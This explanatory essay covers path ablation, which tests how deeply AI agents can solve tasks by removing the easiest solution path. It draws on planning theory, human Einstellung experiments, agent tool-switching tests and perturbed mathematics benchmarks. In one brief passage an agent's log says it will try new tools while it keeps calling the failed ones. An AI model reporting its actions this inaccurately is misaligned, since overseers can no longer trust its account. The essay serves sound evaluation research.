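# Removing the Easiest Solution to Test How Deep an AI Agent's Capability Runs

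## What it means to remove a solution path from a task

Path ablation tests an AI system by removing one way of solving a task, usually the easiest or best known, and rerunning the test with the same goal and grading. The evaluator may remove a standard technique in mathematics, an answer that has leaked onto the web or, in one test of attacks on the Firefox browser, the two easiest bugs. Evaluators do this because an ordinary score doesn't show how the model reached its successes. Two models can each solve 90 out of 100 tasks, one with several workable methods for each task and the other with a single method that happens to fit nearly all of them. Their scores differ only when that single method is removed.

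Training can narrow a model's range of methods while its score improves. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on worked solutions. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded, and also coverage, which is how often at least one attempt in a larger batch succeeded. In a puzzle about chains of variables, single-attempt accuracy kept rising with training, while coverage rose and then fell. Coverage fell when the worked solutions started from a fork and took the right branch without giving a reason, but not when they ran backwards from the target, so that no choice arose. In models trained on school mathematics, the alternatives had not vanished, since forcing the answer to begin with a different likely first word restored much of the lost coverage.

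Repeated attempts can separate models that a single attempt cannot. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 32 attempts at each of a set of arithmetic problems. One model got no four-digit base-7 multiplication right on the first attempt but solved 26% of the problems within 32. A smaller model, tested on seven-digit problems, solved none on the first attempt or within 32. These counts don't show which methods a model used, and it may have used the same one in all 32 attempts. An evaluator has to block one method to learn about the methods a model can use.

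### Terms

We can define the terms with the example of a commuter who must be at the office by nine, where the door log records arrivals. The commuter represents an *agent*, a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, a browser or a code editor. The door log represents the grader.

A *solution path* is one way of getting from the task as given to a result that the grader accepts. A commuter, for example, can get to work by train, bus or bicycle. The *canonical solution* is the path that textbooks, past human solutions or most model runs use, which for the commuter is the train. A *shortcut* earns the score without using the skill that the test is meant to measure, as when a colleague taps the commuter's badge at the office door to record an on-time arrival.

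*Path ablation* means removing or forbidding a solution path while keeping the goal and the grading the same. For example, the railway closes for a day, but a commuter who usually takes the train must still arrive by nine. The ordinary day is the *default version* of the task, and the day without trains is the *ablated version*. *Depth of capability* is how much of the success remains without the preferred path. A commuter who still arrives on time on nine out of ten days without trains has considerable depth of capability, and one who never does has none.

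A change to a problem is a *simple perturbation* if the old method still works after an adjustment, such as when a commuter's usual train leaves ten minutes earlier. It is a *hard perturbation* if the old method fails, such as when the commuter's office moves to a town with no station.

Finally, the evaluator may want to test one particular path. If the test is about cycling and the commuter comes by taxi, the result is an *off-path success*, which means reaching the goal by a path other than the one the evaluator specified. The door log doesn't show how the commuter travelled, so someone has to read the record of the journey. In tests of agents, the reader is often a *judge model*, a language model used to determine which path a run took or whether the run counts.

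### A precise version from automated planning

Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, has an exact form for all this. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, define a task by four sets: the facts F that can be true or false, the actions A, the facts I that hold at the start, and the facts G that must hold at the end. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which govern when it can run, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. Applying action a in state s gives the new state

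γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions that can run one after another from I and that ends in a state containing all of G. Let Π be the set of all plans. Removing an action a from A leaves

Π′ = {π ∈ Π : a does not occur in π}.

Removing *a* eliminates every plan that uses it and creates no new ones. The ablated task is fair only if Π′, the set of remaining plans, has at least one member. If Π′ is empty, the task is unsolvable, and a failure on it provides no information about the agent.

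An evaluator can also restrict an action without removing it. In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) prove that adding preconditions, dropping add effects or adding delete effects never creates new plans. Any action that can run in the restricted task can also run in the original, where it leaves the same facts true and possibly more, so any plan that works in the restricted task also works in the original. The proof assumes that preconditions only require facts to be true. If an action could require a fact to be false, an extra delete effect might make a new plan possible. Unlike an evaluator, they look for the fewest changes that make the goal unreachable, because the goal in their tasks is a flaw, such as a document that is both approved and escalated.

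The survey's running example is a truck with two packages to deliver. One package is enough to work through by hand. The truck and the package start at A, the customer is at D, and the one-way roads run from A to B, B to D, A to C, C to B and C to D. The truck can load only at A and unload only at D. There are exactly three plans, which differ only in the driving:

- Plan 1: load, A to B, B to D, unload
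- Plan 2: load, A to C, C to D, unload
- Plan 3: load, A to C, C to B, B to D, unload

| Action removed | Plans that remain | Still solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| B to D | 2 | Yes |
| C to D | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| A to B and A to C | none | No |
| Load at A | none | No |

If the firm's drivers always use plan 1, closing either of its roads blocks the canonical solution. Closing B to D is more severe, because plan 3 uses that road too. An evaluator might describe both closures as "closing the road through B" and get different results from each. Closing C to D would leave the drivers' usual route open, so their continued success would not be evidence of depth.

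Every plan includes loading. Planning researchers call such an action a landmark, which *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines as an action that every valid plan must contain. A fair ablation cannot remove a landmark. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) tests whether a fact is necessary by removing every action that would bring it about and checking whether the goal is still reachable. To make the check fast, it also ignores delete effects, which makes the task easier. If the goal is unreachable even then, the fact is certainly necessary, but a goal that is reachable in the simplified task may still be unreachable in the real one. An evaluator who wants to show that an ablated task is fair therefore needs to work through a surviving solution to the end. This matters even more for an agent with a shell and a browser, because nobody can write out its full set of actions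 or list all its plans.

### Three ways of removing a path

One way to remove a solution path is to change the problem so that the path no longer works. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with altered facts, such as players' birth dates and clubs' countries. The questions, the table structure, the steps needed to answer and the rule that the table is the authority stay the same. A model that answers from memory can succeed on the real version and fail on the altered one. Changing the problem this way also changes the correct answer and, for some problems, the difficulty.

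Telling the agent not to use the method leaves the problem, its correct answer and the environment unchanged. In the delivery example, the dispatcher tells the driver not to take the road to B, but the road is still there. Someone must therefore check which route the driver took. A poor result may mean that the driver knows no other route, or that the driver took the forbidden road and got no credit for the delivery.

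The evaluator can instead remove the resource from the environment, like digging up the road. The instructions, goal and grader stay the same, and the test doesn't depend on the agent's obedience. But this method is less precise, because digging up the road from B to D blocks plan 3 as well as plan 1. In a computer environment, the evaluator also has to find every copy of the resource, or the path stays open.

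An invented example illustrates the comparison all three aim to make. Models P and Q each solve 90 tasks out of 100. After the evaluator removes the canonical solution, P solves 85 and Q solves 20, so P has kept 94% of its successes and Q 22%. This may mean that P has a general competence and Q has one trick, but Q's drop could have other causes, such as the remaining path being harder. P could also have relied on a second shortcut instead of a general competence.

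Path ablation differs from several checks that resemble it. Rewording a problem, or changing its names and the order of its sentences, leaves every solution path available and tests whether the model is sensitive to surface details. Checking for memorised test items tests whether a model saw those particular questions in training. The usual remedy is to use new questions, but the canonical solution still works on them. In research on the insides of neural networks, ablation means disabling part of the network to see what the model can no longer do, whereas path ablation changes the task and leaves the model intact.

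### Counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues had already set out much of this reasoning in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took 11 tasks that language models did well on and changed the conditions behind them: arithmetic in an unusual number base, a version of Python that counts list positions from one, chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They treated a task as a function from inputs to outputs under a "world", or set of background conditions, and compared the default world with a counterfactual one. The general procedure for solving the task stayed the same, but the answers changed. They also added a comprehension check, an easier question that a model can answer only if it has understood the new condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one.

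GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, added two-digit numbers with 100.0% accuracy in base 10 but 23.4% in base 9, although it passed 90% of the comprehension checks for base 9. When prompted to reason step by step, it scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it scored 99.9% and 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress the remaining gap and attribute it to overfitting to the usual conditions. The improvement deserves as much attention because the model itself had not changed. Most of the ability that seemed to be missing at 38.6% was already there, but the prompt without examples had not drawn it out.

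The base 9 example also shows that whether a perturbation is simple or hard depends on the model's method. Changing the base is a hard perturbation for a model that has memorised decimal sums, but a simple one for a model that adds column by column and carries whenever a column reaches the base. The size of the drop in performance is therefore evidence of which method the model used, as long as the two versions are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues concede that they could not guarantee equal difficulty, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

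Some of their changes let a model convert the task back to the default version. In the logic task, they replaced words to make the premises false, so a statement about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could swap the words back and solve the familiar problem, and they found no good way to forbid this. The drawing task asked for code that draws an object upside down or on its side. There, the prompt did forbid the equivalent move, banning functions such as "rotate" that would have turned an ordinary drawing in a single step.

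Later work has disputed what such drops mean. GPT-4 did poorly on letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, but *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that it reached roughly human level once it could run code to find each letter's position. GPT-4 could handle the analogies but had trouble counting. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with base-7 sums in small reasoning models. By default, these models worked straight through without checking. Making them begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to lead to a longer answer with more self-correction, raised performance by up to 60%.

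Studies have continued to find these drops. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 36.0% when the rules were contrary to fact. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, asked 11 models to work out the results of programs in which familiar operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. Accuracy reached 90% under the normal rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points under changed meanings and more complex programs. Complexity contributed to that fall, so the fall does not measure the effect of the changed meanings alone. *Not What You Meant* (2026) kept program size constant and varied only the stated rule for interpreting "not". The two weaker models scored 78% and 81% where the usual reading gave the right answer,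 and between 30% and 52% where it did not.

Altering Wang and Liu's football tables lowered scores more on tasks that took more steps. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing when it had to look up a single cell, 10 points when it had to connect several tables, and 19 points when it also had to compare entries or put them in chronological order. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the best model at this hardest level, fell from 94.6% to 89.2%.

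## People and agents whose practised method stops working

Psychologists were taking away people's practised methods decades before anyone did the same to a language model. In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments on *Einstellung* (often translated from German as "mental set"), a readiness to use a method that has worked before, even when another would work better.

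### Luchins's water jars

Luchins asked people to measure an exact amount of water with three unmarked jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which jar A holds 21 units, B 127 and C 3, and the goal is 100. The solver fills B and pours from it into A until A is full, which leaves 106 in B. Filling C twice from B then leaves 100. As a formula, the method is B − A − 2C.

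Participants began with a few practice problems that all required this method. They then attempted two *critical problems*, which either the practised method or a one-step method can solve. After those, they attempted an *extinction problem*, which only the one-step method can solve.

| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | Practised method (B − A − 2C) | One-step method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
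| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100, correct | 18, wrong |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20, correct | 20, correct |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42, wrong | 25, correct |

The critical problem corresponds to the default version of a task, where both methods work, and the extinction problem corresponds to the ablated version, where only the short one does. Someone who uses the long method on a critical problem may still be able to find the short one, and the extinction problem shows whether they can.

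According to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), more than 80% of the practised participants missed the short method on the critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a control group that skipped the practice and began with the critical problems. The extinction problem was therefore easy for people who had not just learned another method.

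The critical problems are weaker evidence of a blind spot than the extinction problem. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, observed that a practised solver finishes the long method in a few seconds, so looking for a shorter one would probably take more time than it saved. Keeping to the long method is then sensible. That explanation doesn't cover the extinction problem, where the long method gives the wrong amount.

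Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested Luchins's belief that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Their 81 students solved between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of those with no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two critical problems, and 95% solved the extinction problem. After 10 practice problems, nobody used the short method on both of those critical problems, but everyone solved the extinction problem. After 40, only 43% solved it.

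The students with 10 practice problems strongly preferred one method but could still use a second. Many of those with 40 could no longer use the second, at least for the moment. The students with 40 were also the fastest at the practised method, taking 18 seconds over their last practice problem, against 32 seconds for students who had only one practice problem, so a test made up of practice problems would have ranked them first. The percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen students. Nobody failed the extinction problem after five practice problems, which is similar to the number Luchins used, so the size of the effect must depend heavily on who takes part and how the experimenter runs the session.

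### Chess positions with the familiar win removed

Nobody becomes an expert from a few minutes of practice with water jars, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied chess players, who have years of practice and ratings that measure their skill. In the first position, White had two forced wins. One was a "smothered mate" in five moves, a pattern that good players learn as children, and the other was a less familiar mate in three. In a second version, the experimenters moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the mate in three.

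Players had to find the shortest win. Experts first saw the position with both wins, and those who missed the shorter one then saw the twin. A group of weaker players saw only the twin. The table gives the percentage who found the three-move win, with playing strength in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Playing strength | Standard deviations above average | Both wins available | Familiar win removed |
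|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

Masters who had the smothered mate available did about as well as class B players who did not. Across skill levels, the familiar win lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so wide that the weaker player would almost never win a game. The groups were small, with 6 to 11 players each, but four further positions gave a similar result. Asked for the best move in those positions, candidate masters were right 35% of the time, compared with 47% for average players who saw the positions without the distraction. Every expert found the best move in a fifth, easier position, so the effect also depends on how hard the alternative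 is to see.

Twelve other experts who were shown both wins predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did.

The players who missed the shorter solution all said they had looked for one after spotting the smothered mate, and they had spent about as long looking as those who found it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of candidate masters. While the players believed they were searching for alternatives, they kept looking at the parts of the board involved in the win they had already found. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that on the twin position, the players' gaze was evenly divided at first, then, shortly before they announced the answer, moved to the squares that mattered.

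An easy path can therefore hide an ability as well as make up for the lack of one. The first position alone would have suggested that candidate masters could not find this mate in three, but all of them found it in the twin. Language models can also do better when an easy path is removed, as one did in the Firefox exploit tests when evaluators took away the two easiest bugs, which it had favoured.

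The experimenters asked for the shortest win, so the smothered mate earned no credit. If they had accepted any checkmate, every expert would have passed both versions, and the comparison would have shown no difference. Removing a solution can raise a solver's score only if using it lost the solver something, such as credit or time.

The familiar idea also has to be good enough to hold a player's attention. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) included positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and they gradually looked away from the squares connected with it.

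Removing the familiar solution does not immediately end its influence. Candidate masters who had already struggled with the first position took 78 seconds to solve the twin, while comparable players who had never seen the first position took 37. In a related experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested whether players return to a plan after learning to reject it. They showed twelve specialists in one opening a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a bishop's position ruled it out. In a third position the bishop stayed in place, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did.

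### Agents whose tools silently stop working

Ye (2026) adapted this kind of experiment to language models in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. Psychologists use "set-shifting" to mean moving to a new rule when the old one stops working. The best-known human test of it is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. Each of Ye's agents consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and the record of the session so far.

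In the main version, an agent handles 90 requests to arrange meetings, one after another. For each request, it checks the participants' preferences, time zones and available rooms, finds a free slot, and drafts a message without sending it. To find the slot, it has 15 lookup tools in three groups, A, B and C. The tools take the same inputs and do the same job, differing only in name and description. Only one group works at any time. Calls to the other groups return a failure with no explanation, so the agent can learn which group to use by trying them.

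Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. The agent gets no notice of the change. After request 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three ways: A works again, B keeps working, or C works for the first time. After request 65, each continuation splits into three again, which makes nine endings. The continuation in which B keeps working is a control, because the agent has the same history as in the other two but its method has not failed.

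Ye scores two things. A request counts as completed if the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses the necessary supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email. *Set-shifting accuracy*, written Φ, measures how much of the agent's effort went to the right place. After each change, Ye works out the share s of slot lookups that went to the working group, and then multiplies the shares together:

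Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that always calls one working tool and one failing tool has a share of 0.5 each time. After three changes its Φ is 0.125, even if it completed every request. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, came close to this on one sequence, with a Φ of 0.16 and every request in the final stretch completed. A low Φ can reflect wasted calls rather than failed requests, so completion is the better guide to depth of capability. The table gives completion rates for requests 41 to 65, from 16 runs per model. Its last column gives the completion rate with C as a percentage of the rate when B keeps working.

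| Model | B goes on working | A works again | C works for the first time | Completion kept with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 70% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 49% |

These scores reflect different kinds of behaviour. GPT-5.5 seldom settled on one group. It called several on many requests, usually including the right one. It kept most of its successes by never having depended on a single method, rather than by noticing that one had stopped working and finding another. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, did much the same and completed 99% of requests with C.

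DeepSeek and Gemini behaved more like Luchins's participants. Just before C took over, DeepSeek was sending at least 80% of its lookups to B in 12 of 16 runs, and Gemini was doing so in 10 of 16. When those runs later missed C, DeepSeek went back to B 100% of the time and Gemini 93%. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so habit can't explain most of its failures with C.

Success after a return to A can also mislead. Ye repeated a shorter version of the test in a second harness, pi, with three of the models and four runs each. DeepSeek missed the working group on 72% of requests when that group was B, 75% when it was C, and 0% when A started working again. An agent that never stops calling A will appear to recover as soon as A works again. An agent has to find something new only when the working group changes to one that has not worked before, as in the first changes to B and to C.

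Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's mean accuracy rose the most, from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Accuracy barely changed for MiMo, from 0.13 to 0.15, or for Gemini, from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently switch cleanly but did not do so by default, much as GPT-4 could do more base 9 arithmetic than it showed before it saw worked examples. However, the instruction gives the model the strategy, so the higher scores measure whether a model can carry out a switch, not whether it would think of one. Telling GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek only that a tool was temporarily unavailable had almost no effect on their accuracy, in four or five runs each.

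The wording of tool descriptions affected how many groups of tools an agent called. In two other settings, software incidents and cloud storage, Ye described the same tools either as parts of one service or as rival providers. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents called fewer groups per request when the tools were described as rivals. GPT-5.5 went from calling all five storage groups to about one. Two evaluators could therefore remove the same tool and record different losses if only one of them had described the tools as interchangeable.

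Ye links better adaptation to greater general capability, which would match the chess result that stronger players are less easily trapped. Four models are weak evidence for this, and how well they adapted doesn't closely follow their capability scores. DeepSeek scores 44 on the capability index that Ye uses and MiMo scores 37, but they missed a newly working group about equally often, on 36% and 34% of requests respectively.

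### Straying from a path that still works

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that agents also fail at tasks they are able to do, often because they depart by chance from the canonical solution. The evidence is from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 everyday computer tasks that 22 models each attempted three times. In 515 pairings of a model with a task, or 22.5% of the total, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Because the model and task were the same each time, Lee attributes the mixed results to randomness in how a language model chooses each step.

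Lee defines the canonical path of a task as the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs, excluding runs by the family of the model being measured. A run's adherence to the path is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either. In one task, the canonical set has a tool that fetches structured data, one that writes a file and one that declares the task finished. A run that used only the fetching tool and a web-page reader would share one of four tools, so its adherence would be 0.25.

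Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Lee excluded tools named after the application in the task, or adjusted for run length. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that agents drift from the canonical set gradually, with each call outside it making another more likely.

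The timing of the difference allows another explanation. Successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable through the first half, and the gap then grew to 0.015 three-quarters of the way through and 0.039 at the end. Lee takes this as a sign of gradual drift, but the end is also when a successful agent writes its output and declares the task finished. An agent that has already gone wrong, perhaps by misreading a result, may never make those calls, and its adherence will then be low because it failed. Two of the three canonical tools in the example above belong to this final stage. The clusters of stray calls are also ambiguous, since an agent that needs an unusual tool may well need it several times in a row.

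Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could cause both high adherence and success. Random sampling makes the three attempts comparable at the start, but it can't show which later differences decided the outcome. Lee proposes testing this by splitting runs partway through and steering one copy back to the canonical tools. Lee also recommends restarting runs that have strayed, which is untested too. Lee calculates that restarting the least adherent third would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, assuming restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful ones do.

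Even if the causal claim fails, the mixed results affect how evaluators should read an ablation. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 57.4% of the Toolathlon tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 30.6% all three times. An agent that fails once after a path is removed could easily have failed with the path available, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the path and several without it. Lee's remedy, a monitor that pulls agents back to the usual tools, would do harm in Ye's test, where those tools stop working. This harm would not show up in Toolathlon, because its canonical paths stay open.

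### How far the comparison with people goes

Both people and agents can describe their search for a solution in ways that don't match what they actually searched. In one of Ye's logs, MiMo runs into failures after C takes over and writes that it will try other tools. It then calls tools from A and B, the groups it was already using, and none from C. The chess players likewise reported looking for alternatives while their eyes stayed on the first idea.

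In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) compare how people and language models invent fitness products. Both tend to repeat features of their early ideas, but for different reasons. People do so because one memory activates related ones. A language model produces each word from the preceding text, which includes its early ideas. Deng and colleagues argue that instructions should therefore help models more than people, since a person who tries not to think of something may keep it in mind. The results of Ye's added instruction fit this prediction for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek but not for MiMo or Gemini.

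A person also keeps a practised habit after a session ends, whereas an agent loses its habits from a session once the record of that session is gone, unless the harness stores them. This gives evaluators an advantage over psychologists. Ye could continue one saved session in three directions, but a chess player can't forget the first position before trying its twin.

Habits from training are harder to study because they remain in the model whatever the session contains. Luchins could compare practised people with unpractised ones, but an evaluator who changes a mathematics problem so that a standard technique no longer works rarely has an otherwise identical model that never learned the technique. The evaluator must infer the effect of that training by comparing the model's results on the two versions of the problem.

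## Mathematics problems changed so that the known method fails

Competition mathematics suits this comparison because a small edit can make the standard solution to a problem fail while leaving the wording almost the same. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edits problems from MATH, a widely used collection of American high school competition problems graded from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The best models already solved more than 90% of the collection, so the researchers chose 279 problems, all from level 5. They wrote two new versions of each problem, a simple perturbation that the original method still solves and a hard perturbation that it does not.

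### One problem in three versions

Huang and colleagues illustrate the design with a question about the range of a function, meaning the set of values that y can take. The original function is

y = (x² + 3x + 2) / (x + 1).

The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the function equals x + 2 everywhere except at x = −1, where it is undefined. Since x + 2 takes every real value exactly once and equals 1 at x = −1, the range is every real number except 1.

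The simple perturbation changes the denominator to x + 2. The other factor now cancels, which leaves x + 1 for every x except −2, so the range is every real number except −1.

The hard perturbation changes the denominator to x. Nothing cancels, and dividing gives

y = x + 3 + 2/x.

For positive x, the sum x + 2/x is at least 2√2, its value at x = √2. For negative x, it is at most −2√2. The range therefore contains every number up to 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17) and every number from 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) upwards, but none in between.

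GPT-4o still followed the familiar steps. It rewrote the fraction, noted that y is unbounded in both directions, ruled out x = 0, and answered that y can be anything except 0. This answer misses the gap in the range and wrongly excludes 0, which the function reaches at x = −1. In the first version of the paper, the diagram of this example also gives the wrong ranges for the two easier problems, because it excludes the x-values where the functions are undefined (−1 and −2) instead of the y-values they never reach (1 and −1).

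A less familiar method works on all three versions. If the denominator is x + k, multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in x:

x² + (3 − y)x + (2 − ky) = 0.

A number y belongs to the range if this equation has a real solution other than the forbidden x = −k. The equation has real solutions when y² + (4k − 6)y + 1 is zero or more. For k = 1 that expression is (y − 1)², and for k = 2 it is (y + 1)². Neither is ever negative, so the range is missing only the value that would require x = −k. For k = 0 the expression is y² − 6y + 1, which is negative exactly when y is in the gap.

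For a model that works this way, the third problem would be the same kind of problem as the first two. The problem writers could use only the known solution to judge whether a perturbation was hard.

### Writing and checking the problems

Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote the new versions. They had to change the wording as little as possible while changing the answer, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised one. Each annotator double-checked their own problems, and a second annotator independently checked every answer. Huang and colleagues then reviewed every problem on which o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed with the answer key. This review would miss any error in the key that o1-mini also made.

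Most of the simple perturbations changed a number without affecting the method. The hard ones were more varied, and an annotator might raise the degree of a polynomial to make it harder to factor, remove a symmetry, or replace a small number with one too large to check every case. The hard versions still closely resemble their originals. When Huang and colleagues used each one as a search query among the 279 original problems, the search nearly always ranked its original first.

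The models had no tools, because a short program that tries every possibility can solve many of the problems. A hard perturbation may not block this method. The results therefore apply to models that reason in text, and an agent that could run code might have lost much less accuracy.

### Scores on the hard versions

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the scores of eight, with the drop from the simple set to the hard set in percentage points. The last column gives the hard score as a percentage of the simple score.

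| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16.5 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 12.9 | 86% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 22.6 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 19.7 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 24.4 | 53% |
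| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 21.5 | 32% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 1.8 | 76% |

Huang and colleagues summarise the drops as 10% to 25%, which fits 17 of the 18 models. The share of its original score that each model kept separates the models more clearly than the size of the drop. Llama 3.1 8B lost only five points more than o1-mini, but its total loss was most of its original score.

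MetaMath-13B is the exception, but its small drop is misleading. Huang and colleagues drew problems from both parts of MATH, one for training models and one for testing them. MetaMath solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. After a simple perturbation, which left the known method working, its score on the training problems fell to 7%, so most of its success on them had depended on those exact problems. When the drop is measured from the original problems instead, MetaMath kept only 27% of its score.

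The strongest models show no such pattern. On the hard set, o1-mini scored 79% on problems derived from the training part and 77% on those from the test part, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 77% and 79%.

### What went wrong

To find out why models failed, Huang and colleagues examined hard problems that a model got wrong even though it had solved the original or the simple version. Weaker models often made arithmetic mistakes, missed cases or lacked the necessary mathematical knowledge. Stronger models made fewer of these errors, so it was easier to notice when they used a technique or an assumption from the original problem without checking that it still applied.

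One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, are sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle of the trio, which is true for a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

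In another case, o1-mini solved an altered equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, because it answered the original question, which asked for all the solutions. The altered question asked for only the smallest. The model made this mistake in 5 of 20 attempts and was right in the other 15.

From 20 error cases, Huang and colleagues estimate that memorisation of this sort caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Since o1-mini failed 56 hard problems after solving an easier version, 40% would be about 22 problems, or 8 percentage points, which is half of its drop. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gives about half. By these estimates, other causes account for a large part of the drop, but the true shares could be much higher or lower because 20 cases is a small sample.

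Models seldom repeated the answer to the original problem. On the hard set, only 15% of o1-mini's wrong answers matched it, and the share was below 10% for most models.

### Showing the original problem as an example

Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example, much like Luchins's practice problems.

On the simple set, where the method still works, the example raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 58.4% to 83.2% and GPT-4o from 62.0% to 77.1%. It helped less on the hard set, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 38.7% to 49.5%, GPT-4o rose from 39.4% to 43.0%, and o1-mini stayed at 78.5%.

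With the example, o1-mini newly solved 24 problems and newly failed 24 others, so its score did not change. Huang and colleagues attribute new failures like these to a "misleading effect" of the example. Their count must overstate the effect, since some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved the round-table problem only half the time without any example.

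They also gave 15 models a worked problem chosen at random from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard set, 14 of the models did better with the original problem and its solution than with the random one. This suggests that the original does more good than harm, apparently because the useful mathematics in its solution outweighs the harm from copying it.

### Harder problems or inflexible models?

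One objection to the main result is that the hard versions may just be more difficult. Any solver would then score lower on them, including one that had never learned the original method. Huang and colleagues themselves told annotators that a hard version should require "harder problem-solving skills", and they read the lower scores as a sign that the set is more difficult.

Their design partly addresses the objection. On the simple set, most models lose little accuracy when a problem is edited, so the drop is not a reaction to unfamiliar numbers. The error analysis also identifies answers that only make sense if they were carried over from the original problem. But Huang and colleagues have no measure of difficulty independent of the models, such as the scores of people who had not seen the original problems. Their annotators' judgments of difficulty did not always match the models' results,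 since every model solved a few hard versions after failing both easier ones.

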